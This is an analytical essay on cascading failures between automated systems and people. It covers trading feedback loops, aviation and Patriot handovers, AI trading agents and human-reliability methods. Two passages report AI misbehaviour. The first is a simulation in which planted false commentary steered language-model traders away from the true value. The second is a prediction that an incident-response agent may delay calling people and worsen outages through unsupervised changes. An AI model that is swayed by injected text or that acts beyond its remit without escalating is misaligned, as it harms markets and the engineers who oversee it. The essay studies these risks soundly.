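Suppose two trading programs each sell shares when the price falls. A sale by one lowers the price a little, so the other sells, which lowers the price again. The loop gain, g, is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it goes round such a loop. If g is 1.05, each fall in price is 5% larger than the one before. If one cycle takes time τ, a disturbance that starts at size 1 grows or shrinks as follows:

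size after time T = g^(T/τ)

| Loop gain | Cycle time | Size after 5 seconds | Size after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 second | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1.05 | 1 second | 1.3 | 19 |
| 1.05 | half a second | 1.6 | 349 |
| 1.10 | 1 second | 1.6 | 304 |

Halving the cycle time has about the same effect here as raising the gain from 1.05 to 1.10. Faster machines can therefore make a loop more dangerous even if each program reacts to a given price fall as before.

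Little is visible at first. With a gain of 1.05, one-second cycles and a first fall of 0.01%, the falls add up to less than 0.06% in the first five seconds and 3.5% in the first minute.

At this gain, a disturbance doubles about every 14 cycles. If each cycle takes one second, someone who needs 10 seconds to react can stop the loop before the disturbance doubles. If each cycle takes a hundredth of a second, the formula gives 70 doublings in those 10 seconds. Growth in a real market would stop well before that, because the gain drops below 1 when programs run out of money or reach a limit on what they may hold, or when the price falls far enough to attract buyers.

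The formula leaves out these limits and assumes that the gain stays constant. In a real crash the gain can rise, because a sale of the same size moves the price further once buyers have left. A loop with a gain below 1 can still do harm if something keeps pushing it, because a steady push builds up to 1 / (1 − g) times its own size, or 10 times if g is 0.9.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The US regulators of share trading and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of their report. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

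Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order.

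The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency trading firms used automated trading to buy many of the contracts and quickly resell them. Each resale added to the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although longer-term buyers had not yet absorbed what it had already sold. If each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, it adds k contracts to the volume and therefore 0.09 × k to the program's sales in the next minute. The loop's gain exceeds 1 only if k is more than about 11.

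Near the end, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but added only about 200 to their holdings. But the program took up to a minute to react to a change in volume, so this loop alone can't explain a collapse that took seconds.

The price fell by about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. By 2:45:28, it had dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, so each sale moved the price much further. In a letter published by the SEC, CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second at the end. The last 6 of those points (roughly 0.6%) took 5 milliseconds, too little time for any person to react. These final sales came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

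The exchange's software then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders.

The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold roughly 40,000 more afterwards, while the price was rising rapidly. The sales alone therefore don't explain the crash, and the shortage of buyers probably mattered at least as much.

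That shortage spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed many buyers. Some staff switched to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Some shares had no real offers left, so orders matched placeholder prices at which nobody had meant to trade, and shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., once people had checked their data and resumed trading. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

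### The dispute about the cause

Fortune (2016) reports that the regulators' emphasis on one large sale drew wide criticism and that CME contested it. In 2015, the CFTC announced a case against another suspect, the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, made the supply look larger than it was. According to the complaint, the program ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

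Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). But the timing suggests a limited role. Hedgeweek's account of the court order says that the program's fake orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell, and that Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time. The steepest fall began a minute later, though the fake orders may have driven buyers away beforehand. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), which covered his sentence of a year of home detention, reported only that the trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

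*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that high-frequency firms, which some had suspected of causing the crash, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This is good evidence that a sudden change in their trading didn't cause the fall. They could still have amplified it, because a trading pattern that is harmless when there are plenty of buyers can do a lot of harm when there are few.

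These explanations are compatible, and much of the dispute is about what started the fall. If the gain was above 1 by 2:45, many other pushes could have set off a similar collapse.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

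Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code on its eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

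When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders on the eighth server therefore activated Power Peg. Power Peg kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

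This was a different kind of runaway from the Flash Crash. The counter had provided restraining feedback, since each completed trade brought the router closer to stopping. Without it, the number of trades grew steadily, but not because each round was larger than the last, so the growth formula doesn't apply. Even so, the loss works out at about $10 million per minute of trading.

People had time to prevent all of it. Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

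After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display that limit, and exceeding it did not stop the router. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The router kept trading while they searched for the fault.

In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because customers' orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a fault, and staff probably assumed that the new code had caused this one. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades without anyone having to understand what was causing them. But according to the SEC, Knight had no clear guidance on when to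 do that.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Do AI traders damp or amplify price swings?

The programs in both cases followed fixed rules. A trading program that runs on a language model can read the news and reconsider its strategy. It might recognise that a price is absurdly low and buy, which would weaken the loop. But many such programs might also react the same way to the same story.

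Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned in 2023 that reliance on one model or one source of data could cause a financial crisis. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that the number of models would grow, making trading more varied. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes both positions and gives an example of the effect of a shared error. In 2024, the ride-hailing company Lyft published an earnings report that forecast a rise of 500 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in a measure of profit. The correct figure was 50. Trading programs quickly bought shares, and the price rose about 60% before people noticed the typo.

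*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities in a simulated market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders saw recent prices and an estimate of the true value, and traded alongside simulated traders who bought and sold at random. The larger the share of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

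In this case the loop shrank errors. If traders together close a share s of the gap in each round, the next gap is 1 − s times as large, so with s = 0.5 it halves every time. But even traders who react in the right direction can react too strongly. With s = 2.1, the price would overshoot so far that each gap would be 10% larger than the last. The AI traders seem to have stayed well short of this, because the models that reacted most strongly left the smallest errors.

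Prices could be more accurate without being more stable. In further simulations where the traders also read market commentary, prices fluctuated more as the share of AI traders rose, even when the commentary was neutral. Some of this movement is useful, since a price has to move quickly when the underlying value jumps.

The researchers then used false commentary in every round, telling every AI trader that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should use a lower one. Each increase in the share of AI traders now made prices less accurate. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. With neutral commentary, all of the AI traders' orders had pushed the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, the share fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

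The simulation was a severe test because all the AI traders used the same model and read the same false comments, which attacked the one piece of evidence that could have corrected them. The random traders could not be misled because they ignored all information. Human traders might have believed the comments too, so the experiment shows that shared false information is dangerous, but not that AI traders are more gullible than people.

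The market simulations also don't fully support the paper's title. Its support comes mainly from a separate test, in which seven models responded to 64 market situations. After Ross and colleagues removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value explained, what remained was more alike among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But the simulated markets never mixed different models, and three models are too few to show that more capable ones make a market riskier.

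In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found less herding among AI systems than among people. They repeated classic laboratory experiments on whether investors follow the crowd, with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own private information, but they could be led to herd when the instructions explicitly guided them towards the most profitable decision. Trading firms would presumably give such instructions, so real AI traders may herd more than the main result suggests.

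These experiments suggest that AI traders can reduce mispricing when their information is sound and amplify it when they all receive the same false information. The instructions they are given also matter.

### How similar will AI traders be?

Speakers disagreed about this at a May 2026 panel, transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, pointed out that a single online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets. Two firms with the same algorithm could therefore receive different signals, which would work against herding. Foucault also saw a risk of more herding, because trading algorithms create market data that other algorithms then learn from.

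Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, was more worried. He described a simulation in which AI traders watched the whole market and adapted to each other in real time. Once they made up about 6% of the market, their behaviour quickly synchronised and a series of crises followed. Kedrosky called the work experimental and gave few details, so the 6% figure is only a hint that the threshold could be low.

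Ross and colleagues found no such threshold when information was accurate, even with AI traders alone. This may be because their traders had an estimate of the asset's true value to follow, while Kedrosky's looked for any profit that other traders' behaviour created.

Kedrosky also gave an example from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, such as which words a public figure will use at a press conference. A newspaper reported that betting against every listed word had been profitable. By Kedrosky's account, many programs written with AI entered the market within about two hours, all placing the same bets, and the profit disappeared. One news article was enough to coordinate the programs, whether or not they used the same model.

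Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at the bank Barclays, suggested using models from several suppliers. That may help less than it seems, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### What regulators are considering

AI agents do not yet appear to run much trading on their own. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis.

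Breeden asked whether markets need a counterpart to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. This was a question for research, not a draft rule, but *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report by Seers, describes the speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. In April, the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

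In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, worked with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to launch a simulated market where language-model agents manage portfolios (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The project's aims include finding out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify shocks under stress and which interventions change their behaviour.

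A limit on AI trading would have to allow for what happened to individual shares in 2010, because stopping only the AI agents would also remove their orders to buy, possibly just when they were needed. The limit would probably also have to work automatically. Breeden thinks relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and it would have been impossible in the last half-second of the E-Mini's fall.

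## Conflicting commands and sudden handovers

Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, can't be paused the way a stock exchange can pause trading when events move too fast for people. In these systems, people and machines have to act together in an emergency. This can fail if a person and a machine give opposite orders and there is no rule, known to everyone, about which to obey. It can also fail if a machine hands control to a person who has lost track of a situation that is already abnormal.

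### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both planes, which had been flying at about 36,000 feet.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minutes. Each aircraft carried a working TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that operates independently of ground control. If two aircraft come too close, TCAS first alerts both crews, then directs one to climb and the other to descend.

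| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | Software in Karlsruhe alerts a controller there, who tries to phone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The Zurich controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
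| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS directs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew therefore had two opposite orders for about half a minute. A copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and descended too.

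Either the controller's order or the TCAS orders would probably have prevented the collision alone. The controller's order came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The controller did not know about the TCAS orders because the system didn't send them to the ground. The Boeing's crew couldn't report theirs for 23 seconds, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and another aircraft's call then drowned out part of the message.

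The controller was alone because a colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated at night for years. The controller therefore had to cover two workstations that used separate radio frequencies and had radar screens set to different scales. In the last five minutes, a delayed Airbus approaching a nearby airport took up most of the controller's attention. The controller tried to phone that airport, but technicians had switched off the main phone system for maintenance and the backup was faulty.

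The maintenance had also removed the visual collision warning from the radar screen, and nothing on the screen showed that it was missing. The Karlsruhe controller could not get through either. The main phones came back 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody answered the next three calls from Karlsruhe, probably because the Zurich controller did not know that the phones were working again.

### Why everyone needs the same rule

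The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and they had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

A simple model shows why inconsistent rules are dangerous. Suppose a controller tells one aircraft to descend while TCAS directs it to climb and the other aircraft to descend. Each crew obeys TCAS with probability p, independently of the other. A crew that ignores TCAS follows the controller, or stays level if the controller has given it no order. Both aircraft descend if the first crew obeys the controller and the second obeys TCAS:

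probability that both descend = p × (1 − p)

This is zero if every crew obeys TCAS or if none does. It is 9% if one crew in ten obeys TCAS, and peaks at 25% if half do. When the two orders conflict, a safeguard that only some people follow can therefore be worse than one that everyone ignores. When the controller gives no order, TCAS helps even if only one crew obeys it.

Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft and still works if the controller is busy or has missed the danger. Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now give TCAS this priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation,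 also thought TCAS should take priority, with an exception for dangers such as hitting the ground.

People do not always follow a clear rule. In a near-collision that Swiss investigators described in 2013, one crew first followed TCAS, then obeyed a controller instead. The aircraft came within about 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km) horizontally of each other.

### Bainbridge's "ironies of automation"

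The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a classic account of why handovers go wrong. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

An operator who only monitors a process gets little practice at controlling it, so skills fade, especially the fine timing of actions. But when the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job needs more skill than usual.

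The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly must act on much less information. The warning may also come late, because an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

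Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Training has limits, since instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

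The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies of industrial plants and cockpits. It gives good reasons to expect trouble at handovers, but doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 a.m., the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

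One copilot immediately said "I have the controls" and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot switched off, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing everyone on board.

The crew effectively had much less than four minutes, since the aircraft left its safe flying range in less than one. The original fault, an incorrect speed display in front of the copilot who was flying, lasted at most 61 seconds. By then the aircraft was stalling, and only a crew that recognised the stall could have recovered.

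The French investigators found that the cockpit displays made it hard for the copilots to recognise the problem after the sudden handover. The system showed a series of messages about the consequences of the fault, but no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, at times directing them to raise the nose, which conflicted with the need to lower it to recover from a stall.

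The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A confused pilot could easily conclude that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The captain's return, about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, amounted to a second handover. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything. To understand what was happening, he needed to ask what they had done, but the situation seemed too urgent for questions.

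Loss of skill is only a partial explanation. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so they may never have had the necessary skills. Air France's safety review, which followed several accidents and incidents, found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly. That finding fits Bainbridge's argument but doesn't prove that automation caused the poor handling.

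### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks and classifies objects in the air. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the shootdowns.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also failed to answer an electronic check that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that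 its crew could not see.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if it had been a real missile. They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

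After this, commanders put the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before Patriot fired. This safeguard contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But Patriot was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The Patriot missile's own sensor then found a US Navy F-18. The officer either did not know that the order would make Patriot fire or forgot under pressure.

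Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether its errors are divided by friendly flights or by targets fired on. The US Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft during the 30 days of fighting, compared with nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot's two mistaken attacks amount to about one per 20,000 flights. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, and two of these were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes this rate as unacceptable. The 18% is much more relevant to a crew with a minute to decide whether to fire.

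Crews needed to know when the software was likely to be wrong. Telling them to distrust every alarm would not have solved the problem, since the other nine targets were real. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but according to Hawley, operators' training did not include this information.

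An Army briefing also pointed to a loss of skill. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". According to Hawley, one general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

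### How long drivers need to take over

Some automated cars drive themselves but require the driver to take over when asked. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on these handovers, found that the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Takeover time varied with the driver's age, what they were doing beforehand, the traffic, the urgency of the situation and the type of alert. Results from real cars could also differ substantially from simulator results.

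Many drivers take longer than the average of 2.72 seconds, so a three-second warning isn't necessarily enough. Experiments often give drivers more time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a simulator received the request seven seconds before they would reach a collision ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did until the request.

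Drivers take over more slowly when they have more warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, extending the warning from 4 seconds to 10 would delay the takeover by 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, but the driver would still have more than 4 extra seconds after taking over.

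A short takeover time can also make a handover look safer than it is, because takeover time is a poor measure of whether the driver understands the situation. In the 2026 experiment, drivers received full control as soon as they pressed the brake pedal, whether or not they had worked out what to do next. The copilot on Air France 447 took the controls almost immediately, but the crew still did not understand the problem four minutes later.

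### AI agents as first responders

The systems in these three accidents were conventional automation that followed fixed rules, but people could easily have the same difficulties with AI. Someone who supervises an AI agent can also get out of practice, know little about what has just happened and face a deadline. An agent and a person can also give conflicting orders, so the people who receive them need to know in advance which to obey.

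The autopilot on Air France 447 switched itself off when its data became inconsistent, which at least made the handover obvious, whereas an AI agent may carry on after it has misunderstood the problem. But an agent can explain in ordinary language what it has seen and done, which might have helped the crew far more than a list of fault messages. The explanation is useful only if the agent has understood the problem.

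Many software companies keep engineers on call to respond to failures at any hour. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes a proposal by Boris Tane to give most of this work to AI agents. The agents would investigate each failure, fix what they could and call a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane has started a company based on this idea, but expects most teams won't adopt it.

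The case for the proposal is strong if most failures are routine. Suppose a team has 100 failures a year, and its engineers take an average of one hour to fix each. An agent spends 10 minutes on every failure and fixes 90 of them. The total time lost would fall if people fixed the remaining 10 in less than 500 minutes each on average. But one eight-hour outage can do more harm than many short ones, so the length of each outage matters as well as the total.

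Bainbridge's argument suggests that those 10 failures would become harder for people to fix. If five engineers share the work equally, each would handle two failures a year instead of 20, and both would be ones the agent could not solve. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the same argument to office work, where people increasingly monitor AI agents.

The post treats Bainbridge's observations as still relevant today.

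The evidence an agent collects could help an engineer catch up quickly, but it would not replace the lost practice. It could also mislead the engineer, because the agent that selected it has just failed to solve the problem. An engineer in a hurry may start from the agent's diagnosis instead of diagnosing the problem independently.

Hochstein worries instead that an agent won't call anyone in time. It may try to repair a complex failure and make it worse. People would then have to work out what had originally gone wrong and what the agent had changed, possibly while it was still making changes. That would combine a late handover with conflicting commands. This scenario is a prediction, not an account of a past outage, and Hochstein also expects agents to fix many failures.

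The argument that people lose skills when they rely on automation is stronger than the evidence for it. The Army briefing on Patriot and Air France's safety review both describe poor skills, but neither compares the same people before and after they came to rely on automation. The effect on engineers would also depend on how often they still handled failures themselves and whether they practised in other ways.

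## Methods for predicting cascades

Several methods try to predict how a failure at one step will affect the rest of a network, so that engineers can find weaknesses like those in Zurich's control centre or Knight Capital's router before they cause an accident. These methods need different information and produce different kinds of results.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
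|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and event trees | Failure probability of each step | Probability of a bad outcome | Misleading if steps fail together and the tree omits the cause |
| Human reliability analysis | Conditions in which a person works | Probability that the person makes an error | Weakly supported numbers |
| STPA | Diagram of who controls what | List of unsafe actions, including late ones | No probabilities |
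| REPA | Measured responses of AI agents | Ranking of how strongly errors spread | No people, and only rough sizes |
| Simulation | Rules for how each node behaves over time | Possible courses of events | Hard to check against real networks |

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with one event and splits at each later step, depending on whether that step succeeds or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end badly gives the probability of a bad outcome.

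In the ambulance chain, the AI system ranked 10% of calls wrongly. The dispatcher missed 40% of these errors and spoiled 5% of the correct rankings. Suppose the crew leader then notices 30% of the wrong rankings and never spoils a correct one. Two paths end with a crew acting on a wrong ranking:

| AI system | Dispatcher | Crew leader | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (10%) | Misses the error (40%) | Misses the error (70%) | 2.8% |
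| Right (90%) | Spoils the ranking (5%) | Misses the error (70%) | 3.15% |

The total is about 6%, the same as the one-node equation gives for the two people in turn.

A fault tree traces a bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Here, a crew acts on a wrong ranking only if the dispatcher passes one on *and* the crew leader misses it. The dispatcher passes one on by missing the AI system's error *or* by making a new one. Since the crew leader's miss is part of every combination, halving its probability would halve the chance that a crew acts on a wrong ranking, to 3%. Halving the AI system's error rate would reduce that chance only to 4.7%.

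These calculations go wrong if the same conditions make several steps fail together. Suppose half of all calls arrive during surges. The dispatcher misses 10% of the AI system's errors in quiet periods and 70% in surges, and the crew leader misses 45% and 95%. The averages are still 40% and 70%, so a tree built from them still shows 2.8% of calls on the first path. The true figure is 3.55%, the average of 0.45% in quiet periods and 6.65% in surges. The tree can underestimate by a larger proportion when the checks are more reliable. If each person missed 1% of errors in quiet periods and 19% in surges, multiplying the averages would give 1% of errors missed by both, but the true figure would be 1.8%.

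*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), a manual for nuclear risk analysts, describes two ways to account for a shared cause. An analyst can include the cause in every branch it affects, or use an approximation such as the beta factor. For example, the maintenance in Zurich that disabled both the main phones and the visual collision warning would belong in the branches for both. But someone has to think of the shared cause first, and then find out how each step performs when it occurs.

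### Estimating human error with SPAR-H

A tree also needs an error probability for each human step. Human reliability analysis estimates it from working conditions such as training, stress and time. SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is a simple and widely used example. It starts with an error probability of 1% for diagnosis, which includes any decision, and 0.1% for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst then multiplies the starting probability by a number for each of eight factors, including the available time.

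The time factor depends on how the available time compares with the time the task requires. The last column shows the sources that *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) gives for the diagnosis values.

| Available time | Multiplier | Probability of a wrong diagnosis | Time allowed in the original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than required | None (error certain) | 100% | 1 minute |
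| Just enough | 10 | 10% | 20 minutes |
| Slightly more than required | 1 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| Up to twice what is required | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 hour |
| More than twice what is required | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1 day |

The tenfold increase for "just enough" time originally comes from THERP, a 1983 handbook on nuclear plants, and reflects the difference between having 30 and 20 minutes to diagnose a fault in a reactor control room. Applying it to a dispatcher with 20 seconds assumes that only the ratio of available to required time matters, which nobody has established.

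SPAR-H also has no factor for wrong advice from an AI system. The nearest equivalent is probably a missing or misleading display, which has a multiplier of 50. A dispatcher who sees a wrong risk score would then miss the error 50% of the time. If time is also barely adequate, multiplying by another 10 gives a "probability" of 500%. SPAR-H deals with this by using a different formula, where b is the starting probability and m is the product of all the multipliers:

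error probability = b × m / (b × (m − 1) + 1)

With b = 0.01 and m = 500, the result is 83%. In the event tree, the share of calls in which the AI system's error gets past both people would rise from 3.5% to 5.8%.

This estimate is less precise than it looks. The multiplier of 50 came from a value for manual controls that work against strong expectations, such as a knob that turns the wrong way. That value has little to do with a plausible but wrong risk score. An analyst who also counted the dispatcher's stress as high would double m and get 91%. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence twice, but stress and lack of time are hard to separate.

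Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the method does not guarantee valid estimates, and that the factors may not multiply or act independently. Where the handbook had no suitable figure, the developers often relied on expert judgement. Between 1995 and 2005, they raised the multiplier for missing procedures from 10 to 50 and cut the one for poor teamwork in diagnosis from 10 to 2.

### Predictions against real crews

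The NRC supported an international test of this kind of method. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simulated reactor emergencies in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. The predictions varied widely between methods and were often too optimistic about the hardest tasks.

In one task, crews had to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator after important radiation readings had failed. Half of the crews failed, although one team of analysts had estimated a 2% chance of failure. On another task, a different team of analysts had estimated 2.5%, and every crew failed. These teams had used ASEP and THERP, the methods from which SPAR-H developed. They had assumed that crews following written procedures would no longer need to diagnose anything.

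Some estimates were also too high. One was a 31% chance of failure for a task that no crew failed. The NRC concluded that no method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, so an analyst can't treat any of them as a safe upper limit. It found SPAR-H's arithmetic easy to follow, but how well a reader can follow the choice of a particular multiplier depends on what the analyst writes down.

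The simulator was much better at revealing very bad predictions than at confirming good ones. If all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level, so the result can't distinguish SPAR-H's 1% estimate from its 10% estimate. The study also couldn't fully separate the quality of a method from the skill of the people using it. A later American study addressed this by having several teams apply each method, as Forester, Dang and colleagues explain in *Lessons learned from the US HRA empirical study*.

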